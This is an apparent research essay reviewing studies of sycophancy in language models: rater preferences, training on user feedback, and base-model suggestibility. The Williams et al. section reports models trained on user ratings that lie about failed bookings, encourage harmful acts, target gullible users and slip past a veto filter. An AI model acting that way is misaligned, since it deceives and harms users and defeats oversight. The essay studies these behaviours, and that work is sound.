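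The old system also shows the limits of the independence that Adam Smith thought came from having many customers. If all plants paid the same, an audit team with fifteen of them, the most it could take, would have lost only about 7 percent of its fees by offending one. But if the team became known as strict, it could have lost many clients at once.

### Need without extra gain

Many employees can't afford to lose their jobs, so surveys of them may be a better way to study need. *The impact of abusive supervision on employee counterproductive work behavior* (2025) describes research in which employees whose supervisors had mistreated them for a long time were more inclined to ingratiate themselves. They may have flattered to avoid harm rather than to win a reward. But employees who could easily find other work may have left, so those who stayed to answer the survey may have been unusually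 dependent, unusually patient or both.

Such surveys usually rely on what people report about themselves. *How do Dark Triad traits predict workplace deviance?* (2026) used a common 24-item questionnaire on which employees rate, from "never" to "almost always", how often they do things such as flatter or agree with a supervisor. Someone who flatters out of fear may be reluctant to say so, and someone who sincerely admires their supervisor may give answers that look like flattery.

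To separate the effect of needing a reward from the effect of its size, researchers could guarantee some workers a wage that covers their rent and pay others much less, then have the same kind of supervisor decide whether each worker gets the same bonus. If the poorly paid workers agreed with the supervisor more, the reason might simply be that a hundred dollars matters more to a person who is behind on the rent. The supervisor must not know who is poorly paid, because those workers might otherwise hold back their praise to avoid looking desperate.

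## Whether human raters and users reward agreement

The students in Jones's study agreed less with a supervisor who seemed to care mainly about output. Similarly, training on ratings can make a model flatter people only if agreeable answers tend to get better ratings than frank ones. Paid raters judging answers to strangers may prefer different answers than users asking about their own lives.

### Early evidence from preference data

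Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants adjusted their answers to please the user. The assistants often commented more favorably on the same poem if a user said that he liked it or had written it. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, then looked for the source of this behavior in the comparisons that developers use to train reward models.

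"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers choose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal. Using only these features, it correctly predicted 71 percent of the choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

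Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of whether raters chose it. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 percent. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and the regression held it fixed, which suggests that raters did not prefer agreement only because the user was right. But GPT-4 judged which answers were truthful, and where it was wrong, some of the raters' preference for truth could have been counted as a preference for agreement.

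A second test directly compared agreement with truth, using 266 prompts in which a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The curtness of the bare corrections may therefore explain much of the 95 percent figure. The agreeing answers also had an unusual advantage. To test how judges would handle a very capable flatterer, Sharma and colleagues had picked each one from 4,096 attempts with the help of a reward model.

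Crowdworkers then made the same choice between agreeing answers and explained corrections, without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. None of them was the user who held the misconception, so the agreeing answer did not flatter them. When they chose it, they had probably failed to see that it was wrong. A speaker can benefit from such errors as easily as from vanity, but would lose that benefit if raters were better informed.

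Sharma and colleagues also tested how optimizing answers for a reward model's score affects sycophancy. They used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers made the selected one less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise arguments the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before this training began, so the earlier stages had probably contributed to it.

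Sharma and colleagues got their clearest result by adding a user's request for truthful answers to the start of the conversations a reward model scored. Its choices became consistently less sycophantic. Since the network and the candidate answers were the same, the reward model without the request must sometimes have scored agreement above an available truthful answer. In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each of the most difficult misconceptions. The response the reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always chose a truthful response when there was one.

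### An audit of three datasets

A rater who prefers "Yes, that's right" to a needless quibble may be right to do so. This possibility is the most serious challenge to the idea that models flatter because raters like flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sorted users' claims by whether they deserved agreement, to find out how much of the preference for agreement is harmless in this way.

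The researchers, who worked at Meta, sampled three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers play a user. Chatbot Arena is an open website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers, a design meant to capture diverse values.

A language model labeled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 answers, its labels matched the majority view of three human judges 92 percent of the time. The main measure, the margin, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

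| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Many comparisons were ties, and a reward model can't learn anything about agreeableness from those. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. The 59 percent figure is near the 56 percent that Sharma and colleagues' six-point limit would allow.

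Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When users made valid factual claims, the margin was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 4.1 points in Community Alignment.

The datasets differ most where agreement is least appropriate. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but only +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters in Community Alignment also preferred the less agreeable answer, by 7.7 points, when users made unsupported claims about themselves, a case close to that of the host and his poems. The exact figures are uncertain, because the audit reports any group with more than 100 comparisons, and chance alone could move the margin in a group that small by around 15 points.

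The importance of the subject had no consistent effect either. From low to high stakes, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. But raters preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. They may have thought that correcting such a user was pointless or would sound rude.

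Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the claim that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. Raters reward undeserved agreement in some of the data, but how much depends on who they are, what they read and what they are told to judge. For the dependence thesis, this means that training on human approval differs from depending on a single patron, because raters vary in what they reward. A model trained on Chatbot Arena votes about users' moral mistakes would be rewarded more for flattery than one trained on Community Alignment.

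### Why a small preference can matter

Training can amplify a preference as small as 59 to 41. In the Bradley–Terry model, 59 percent corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36. Suppose a reward model gives every agreeing answer this advantage, even when the user is wrong, and the assistant starts out agreeing with a false claim 30 percent of the time. Under the formula for constant rewards, a pressure of β = 2 raises this to 47 percent and β = 4 raises it to 64 percent. With Community Alignment's 52 percent, the same pressures raise it only to 34 and 39 percent.

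Chatbot Arena's margin on invalid moral claims implies a stronger push toward agreement. With no ties, a margin of 23.4 points would mean that the more agreeable answer won 62 percent of the comparisons, and any ties would raise its share of those that had a winner. In the earlier worked example, a 62 percent preference took the assistant from 30 to 54 percent. These figures are illustrative, because the audit's scale also counts small differences in tone, such as between a strong challenge and a soft one, and real scores vary from answer to answer.

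Raters often reward agreement only where it is warranted, but a reward model trained on their choices may still favor agreement with false claims. One possible reason is that the model can't always distinguish true claims from false ones. Suppose 90 of 100 users in a dataset are right about some point of tax law, and raters prefer the answers that confirm what those users said. A reward model that can't reliably identify errors in tax law can still predict most of these choices by scoring confirmation highly. It will then give a high score to an answer that confirms the other ten users' mistakes.

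In this case the raters don't prefer flattery, but the assistant is still rewarded for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that data full of valid claims could teach a general link between agreement and reward. They did not train any models on the three datasets, so their audit can't show how often this happens. A reward model that can reliably distinguish valid claims from invalid ones might learn to reward truth instead, since truth predicts the raters' choices on both kinds of claim.

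### Raters who wrote the question

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief. A rater may find it more supportive or less embarrassing for the user, even if he doesn't share the belief. Or he may prefer it because he shares the belief, a preference they call self-agreement.

Shapira and colleagues base their conjecture about author-coupled rating on self-agreement, since someone who sincerely states a false belief certainly holds it, while a stranger may not. They do not test the conjecture.

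Suppose one person in five holds a certain false belief. People who hold it pick the agreeing answer 80 percent of the time, and everyone else picks it 30 percent of the time. If people who hold the belief ask the questions and rate the answers themselves, the agreeing answer wins 80 percent of the comparisons. If randomly chosen strangers rate the answers, it wins 40 percent. Training on the askers' ratings would therefore make the assistant agree with the mistake more often, and training on the strangers' ratings would make it agree less often.

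Independent raters help much less with popular mistakes. If nine people in ten hold the false belief, they will pick the agreeing answer 75 percent of the time, nearly as often as the authors themselves. They should help most with beliefs that hardly anyone shares, which often include a man's high opinion of his own poems. The author may also enjoy hearing that he is right, as Plutarch would have expected, and this would make him favor agreement more than his belief alone would.

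The differences between the audited datasets don't test the conjecture, because the result depends on which comparison is used. On invalid moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, who vote on answers to their own questions, favored agreement far more than the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF did. That fits the conjecture, but HH-RLHF had the larger margin overall, and the two datasets were equal when ties were excluded.

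Each of these comparisons changes more than the rater's relation to the question. The datasets also differ in the raters' countries and instructions, the subjects users raised, the models that wrote the answers, and the number of answers offered. A visitor trying to find the better of two models may judge differently from an annotator in a study of values, regardless of who wrote the question.

In a direct test, researchers would collect questions in which people express mistaken beliefs and generate one set of answers to each. The people who wrote the questions and a group of strangers would rate these answers under the same instructions. The researchers would then train a separate reward model on each group's ratings and compare how much more reward each model gives to answers that agree with the mistake than to answers that correct it. Including some strangers who hold the same mistaken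 belief would help separate a preference for answers that match one's own beliefs from the pleasure of being told one is right. Sharma and colleagues' study of misconceptions used only independent raters, so it supplies only half of this design.

*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered by researchers at Bocconi University, Stanford University and Sciences Po, could help show whether people reward an AI for agreeing with them or because they think its answer is correct. The registry lists the trial as in development. Participants will answer 40 multiple-choice questions, see an AI answer to 30 of them, estimate whether the AI is correct and rate its answer with up to five stars. The researchers will vary when participants learn the correct answers. If people who already knew they were wrong still gave more stars to an AI that agreed with them, a belief that its answer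 was correct could not explain the higher rating.

### How often models take the user's side

Many users ask chatbots about quarrels and plans, where there may be no fact to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what such users had done or meant to do. It found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

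Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a model is "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user's view. Read as a relative increase, this figure greatly understates the gap, because the underlying numbers are differences in percentage points. On one set of questions in the study, people endorsed an action 39 percent of the time, and a 49 percent relative increase would put models at only 58 percent.

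On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users about 87 percent of the time on average, more than twice the human rate of 39 percent and 48 points above it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives differences of 38 to 55 points for individual models. The Jerusalem Post reports a rate of 94 percent for the highest model, which matches the 55-point difference.

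The other comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had blamed the poster, so the human endorsement rate was zero. The models endorsed the poster in 51 percent of cases, which cannot be expressed as a relative increase over zero. According to Stanford University (2026), the figure of 49 covers both the general questions and the Reddit posts, and it is close to the average of 48 and 51.

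The rate of 87 percent also leaves out answers that neither explicitly endorsed nor explicitly rejected the user's action. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 general questions got an answer that counted. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also measured explicit endorsements as a share of all answers. Most of the models still endorsed the user's action more often than people did, but two did not. They tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer assistants may behave differently.

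These rates measure how often models side with users, but they don't show that users reward it. A model could side with users because its developers trained it on kind examples, or because people who write advice online are often kind.

### What users prefer

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out what users like. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

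Participants rated the replies that took their side 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They trusted the source more and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions. In the live chat, willingness to return was about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends, so their approval didn't reflect better advice for the relationship.

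However, according to the preprint, the chatbot in the other group was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have liked the sycophantic chatbot partly because the other one condemned them. The study had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live chat, so some participants who were told they were right may have been right.

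The experiments give weak evidence about author-coupled rating. If people mainly enjoy approval of their own conduct, the preference for the agreeing reply should have been stronger in the live chat than in the imagined conflicts. It was somewhat weaker. Participants rated the agreeing reply about 0.5 points higher in quality in the live chat, compared with 0.6 and 0.9 points in the imagined conflicts. But one reply to an imagined conflict differs in many ways from a long conversation about a real one, and participants in the imagined conflicts had tried to take the user's point of view.

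In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so its advantage seems to have come from how the conversation felt.

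More agreement doesn't always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked to an ordinary assistant, an "objective" version, or a mildly or strongly sycophantic one. They were most satisfied with the ordinary assistant and least satisfied with the objective version. The ordinary assistant was already fairly sycophantic in separate tests, which may explain why making it more sycophantic didn't raise satisfaction.

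*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern for trust. On average, participants gave a balanced chatbot 5.49, one that reinforced their opinion 5.17, and one that opposed it 4.56. They tended to praise the opposing chatbot's reasoning and logical arguments even though they trusted it less. Because opposition lowered trust but agreement had no advantage over balance, a model trained on such ratings would learn to avoid contradicting people but might not learn to echo them.

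Users may also dislike flattery that they recognize. Rehani and colleagues had participants rate chatbots on uncritical agreement, excitement and obsequiousness (a fawning manner). The more obsequious a chatbot seemed, the less people trusted it (correlations of around −0.3) and the less they intended to use it. Excitement correlated positively with both trust and intended use, while uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with either. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users complained that its feedback meant nothing because it would validate any position, while others valued the support.

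This resembles the ingratiator's dilemma, except that a chatbot's users may not suspect that it has anything to gain. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants in the live chat for their impressions, 7 percent of those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8 percent of those who had talked to the critical one. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, agreement did more to make people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends if they thought their adviser was objective.

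## Training experiments that reward models for approval

Ratings show which answers earn a reward, but to learn how training on that reward changes a model, researchers have to change the training and compare the resulting models. One such experiment resembles patronage because the users who received the model's answers also decided its reward.

### Training on users' own feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the users they advised, who were played by other language models. The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. After each round of conversations, an algorithm made answers with very good ratings more likely and answers with very bad ratings less likely, and the updated model held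 the next round.

There were four kinds of conversation, and the model learned something different in each:

- Some users described a destructive urge, such as a temptation to take drugs, and wanted support for it. The model learned to encourage them.
- Others wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
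- Others were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had tried it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Others asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

Before this training, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some bad advice and a good deal of political agreement. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, changed similarly.

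Unlike the other cases, the lie about the ticket earned a good rating because the user couldn't see the error message. A better-informed user would have rated it lower. The user who wanted support for taking drugs already knew everything relevant and liked the answer anyway, as the host likes praise of his poems.

Because the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, the experiment can't show how often real people reward such answers. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with the hesitant smokers is unrealistic. The experiment does show that if users reward encouragement of this kind, ordinary training can quickly teach a model to give it, even one previously trained to refuse.

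### Users who could be swayed

In real conversations about drugs or violence, many people would presumably prefer an honest answer. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first setting with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded sound advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. A short description of each user hinted at which group he belonged to, for example by implying that he was gullible and relied too much on the chatbot, or that he made his own decisions.

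Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions didn't reveal that these users were gullible.

After the same training, the same model was candid with one user and flattered another. Only the users' tastes differed, so this is good evidence that the listener's taste determines what a speaker under pressure will say. It also fits the covariance result of Shapira and colleagues, under which the same training can raise agreement on some prompts and lower it on others.

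The result also shows a limit to Adam Smith's argument about customers. A hatter who can tell which two of his hundred customers are vain can flatter those two and be honest with the other 98. The sensible customers protect the vain ones from flattery only if he has to treat everyone alike.

A model trained on paid raters' judgments usually has to treat raters alike because, as Williams and colleagues point out, it normally knows nothing about the one who will judge its answer. It can only learn what pleases raters on average. A user's own messages, however, reveal a lot about him. This is another reason to expect more flattery when users rate answers to their own questions, besides their tendency to share any mistaken beliefs in those questions.

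### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried to keep the model honest by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behavior only slightly, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. In terms of the weak form of the dependence thesis, users' approval was now a much smaller part of what shaped the model, yet the model kept flattering them. This is probably because the added data came from other conversations. A guest who earns three quarters of his living by copying documents can still gain by praising the poems at dinner, because his income from copying doesn't depend on what he says there.

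As a second safeguard, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed those it found harmful before they could be used for training. This often helped, but none of the tested versions worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the veto stopped the trained model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather, and GPT-4o-mini often didn't veto these conversations.

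If a filter removes only some kinds of flattery, the kinds it misses gain an advantage. The patrons Plutarch wrote about had the same problem with flatterers who pretended to be frank.

In the conversations about drugs and politics, the judge caught most of the bad answers, but the model still learned to give them. The borderline answers that the judge let through were enough to push the model toward bad ones.

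Standard tests also missed much of the damage. The model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training on user feedback, and when only 2 percent of users could be swayed, they were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the model much safer in the conversations where the problem arose. Tests made up of ordinary questions contain few of the cues that set off the flattery.

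Williams and colleagues also let a model write out its reasoning before it answered. When the model encouraged a user, the reasoning nearly always justified this as being for the user's own good. A human flatterer might tell himself the same thing. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so these passages are weak evidence about whether the model had any motive.

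### A rubric in place of a listener

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, another small Meta model, on scores from a language model that graded answers according to written instructions. The grader did not play a listener who wanted something, as the simulated users had.

The instructions came from 20 values that sound harmless, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, the model Claude Opus wrote a rubric without any mention of sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The one for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A second rubric for each value rewarded its opposite, and the training was otherwise identical.

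After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the 20 values agreed with users they should have corrected 39.88 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.93 percent for the models trained on the opposite rubrics. The rate was higher for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points. Models trained with a judge given neutral instructions had a rate of 37.89 percent, so rewarding the values accounted for about two points of the three-point average difference, and rewarding their opposites for about one. These figures compare trained models with each other and don't show how much any model changed during training.

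The effect is small, and the researchers made it easier to find by searching a list of 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. When they picked 20 values at random instead, the direction of the difference varied from value to value. So the experiment doesn't show that training with an AI judge generally makes models more agreeable.

The experiment does show that flattery can develop without anyone enjoying it. The judge had no work of its own to be praised, and the users in the prompts never saw the answers. A rule that rewards what a vain host would reward can take the place of his taste. The gap between the two sets of models also grew with training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. If optimization pressure stands in for dependence, this gives some support to the weak form of the thesis, since more pressure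 increased the effect of the same rubrics.

### Warmth without a reward

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten answers. They used no reward, and no person or model rated what the five models wrote.

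The warm models made more mistakes on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap was about 11 points when the user added a false belief and 11.9 points when the user said he was sad. The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.

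The warm models were also less accurate when the user expressed no opinion they could agree with, so much of the drop in accuracy is not flattery in any ordinary sense. But the drop was larger when the user expressed a false belief, which suggests that the models had also become more willing to agree.

As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before, so fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. On tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest did worse on one test.

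This experiment shows that a model can become more sycophantic without anyone approving of its agreement. It is weaker evidence against the strong form of the dependence thesis, because all five models were finished assistants whose earlier training may have included approval. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two explanations, and only the first would count against the strong form. The first is that people's writing may often be kind at the expense of honesty, so a model that imitates kind writing becomes less honest too. The second is that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during earlier training, and the new examples brought out that tendency.

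### Models that nobody has rewarded

A better test is whether base models, which have only learned to continue text, already side with users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, which has conflicted for years. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models agreed with a user's stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no agreement. Only some of OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly sided with the user.

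Yao and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement comes from counting how often answers change. Suppose a model favors the right answer, C, over B by 3 points on a logarithmic scale, and a user says he thinks the answer is B, which moves the model 2 points toward B. The model will still answer C. A less certain model that favored C by only 1 point would switch to B after the same 2-point shift. Post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, makes models much more certain of their answers, so a finished assistant may change its answer less often than its base model even if the user's remark shifts both equally.

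They therefore measured certainty and movement separately in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, using multiple-choice questions. A wrong suggestion placed before the question moved every base model, but much of this effect did not depend on who made the suggestion. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a specialist professor saying that the answer was B, and leaning toward any letter it has just read does not make a model a flatterer.

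The rest looks partly like a reasonable use of evidence, since a professor swayed the base models more than a stranger who was usually wrong did. But on the main set of questions, insisting made a user more persuasive and a professor less so, which fits that explanation less well. Perhaps the models had learned from ordinary text that people tend to give in to whoever is talking to them. In that case they were copying human flattery, or human politeness, before anyone had rewarded them for it.

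Yao and colleagues also tested what happens when a user objects after the model has answered correctly. An objection with no reason or alternative answer rarely made the base models change answers they were certain of. Every later version gave up its correct answers more often than its base model did. When the user named a wrong alternative, some finished assistants accepted it almost every time, however certain they had been.

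The timing of the change weakens its apparent support for the dependence thesis. In the Tülu 3 family, the version that gave in most had only been fine-tuned on example answers, and training on preferences then made it firmer. In the OLMo 2 family, the models gave in more after every stage. So a model can learn to back down through imitation alone, before any of its own answers are compared. The examples might still reflect the taste of whoever wrote or chose them, who may have liked assistants that apologize.

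Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also trace the weakness mainly to post-training. They added misleading cues to questions, such as a user's wrong suggestion or a false earlier answer by the assistant. Four of five base models switched to the wrong answer less than 5 percent as many times as their finished versions did. But this compares the number of switches, and a model could switch only on questions it answered correctly without the cue. A base model that often fails at the question format has fewer such questions, which might explain some of the difference.

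The fifth base model, Qwen2.5, switched about one and a half times as often as its finished version. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may explain the result, though they couldn't test it. If they are right, a base model can pick up an assistant's habits without any approval training of its own.

The largest study, Huang and Cai's *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), points to the same difficulty. It followed 30 model families and sub-families through 741 stages of training. Huang and Cai gave each model a short moral story, such as one about a person who puts peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend, and added a verdict to the conversation as if the model had given it. A user then disagreed or made a neutral remark.

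In most cases the models gave in to the user before post-training began, and later training could raise or lower the rate. One OLMo 3 model changed suddenly. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, it reversed its verdict 24 percentage points more often after disagreement than after a neutral remark. The developers then added text containing instructions and answers to its training data, and after 2,000 more steps the difference was 59 points. Apertus changed only when it was fine-tuned on example answers, while K2-Horizon gave in from the first version that Huang and Cai could measure.

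These results partly conflict with those of Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers. This may be because Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers that the model had reached itself, while Huang and Cai supplied the first verdict, right or wrong. A model may be more likely to change a verdict it wouldn't have given, and changing a wrong verdict isn't a fault.

Together, these studies strongly suggest that models can give way to users without approval training. They are less decisive about the strong form of the thesis, because some of what the base models do is mere suggestibility, some is a sensible response to evidence, and some may come from text that approval-trained assistants wrote. A clean test would need a base model trained without any such text, which is increasingly hard to find among models trained on recent pretraining collections.

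### Preference training without preferences

Sycophancy that appears during preference training may have a cause other than a preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers used direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers, one labeled better and the other worse, without a separate reward model.

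After DPO, the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user 32 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before. Yet hardly any of the training pairs showed a user disputing an answer, and the answers labeled better endorsed users' views no more often than those labeled worse. The labels even slightly favored correction over flattery. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was labeled better just 10.6 percent of the time.

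Most of the increase came from pairs that nobody had rated. The developers had labeled every answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model also gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave in 35 percent of the time. When they labeled the tiny model's answers as better instead, the rate was 0.6 percent.

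The student evidently picked up one of the large model's habits from answers that didn't display it. Similarly, an apprentice who copies whatever his master does differently from a clumsy rival may acquire the master's deference to customers, though no customer has ever rewarded him. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of teachers, the teachers' relative readiness to give in explained about three quarters of the variation among the students.

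This finding separates the mathematical method from the approval, which the phrase "approval training" tends to conflate. The method needs only labels. It can make a model more sycophantic even when the labels record no one's opinion, and it can also make a model less sycophantic, as happened slightly in the official version of Tülu 3. A rise in sycophancy during preference training is therefore weaker evidence for the dependence thesis than it looks, unless someone has also checked what the labels reward. The large teacher may have learned its own sycophancy from people's approval, but the experiment didn't test that.

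### Knowing more about the user

A model's flattery can also increase with no further training. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models messages in which invented users made claims that often needed correcting. The models failed to correct the user 6.97 percentage points more often when a one-paragraph profile of the user came first. The failure rate rose for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

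A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the effect. The right profile also had less effect when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated it from the message. The users were invented and each message was written to encourage agreement with that particular user, so the figure may not hold in ordinary conversations.

The models in this experiment had a better idea of whom they were talking to, but neither the reward nor anything that could count as their dependence changed. Prendergast's worker likewise shades his report more when he gets a clearer impression of his manager's view. If a guest becomes more flattering because he has got to know his host, an observer might wrongly conclude that the guest has become more dependent.

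The models also failed to correct users who seemed closed to disagreement much more often than users who seemed open to it. The rate for closed users was 34.2 percent, compared with 14.0 percent when the models had no user profile. Raters showed a similar preference in the same researchers' audit of human choices. Training on such choices could have produced the models' behavior, but so could imitating people, who also learn not to argue with someone stubborn.

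### Agreement and praise inside models

Most of these experiments measured agreement with false claims. The guest is best known for praise, which may have different causes. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for both behaviors inside several open models.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over answers that agreed with a user's false claim, then subtracted the average over answers that didn't. The difference, called a direction, is a pattern of change that goes with sycophantic agreement. They found directions for exaggerated praise and for agreement with true claims in the same way.

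Throughout the model, the direction for praise was nearly at right angles to the directions for agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with a user who is wrong. The two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers but separated later, even though the model may use the same words in both cases. Adding one direction to the model's internal numbers as it wrote increased the matching behavior and hardly changed the others. For example, this could make a model accept that 18 minus 12 is 5 without making it call the user brilliant.

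Such directions can exist long before any approval training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for several character traits emerge early in pretraining, and that adding these early directions to a finished assistant's activations can still change its behavior. A base model can have a direction for flattery without being a flatterer, just as a novelist can write a convincing courtier without being one. A model trained on many novels has to represent flattery to predict what a courtier will say next.

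Agreement and compliments could share a cause even though their directions are separate. Users who reward both could strengthen both, much as one patron can teach a guest to laugh at his jokes and admire his horses. But because the directions are separate, we can't assume that a result about one behavior holds for the other. The pairs that made OLMo 3 give in to objections may not have affected its compliments, which Blank and colleagues didn't measure.

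Sharma and colleagues followed a second Anthropic model through reinforcement learning. It increasingly adjusted its feedback on users' work and its factual answers to suit the user, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. That tendency had grown in Claude 2 during training with a different reward model.

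## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and who depended on approval

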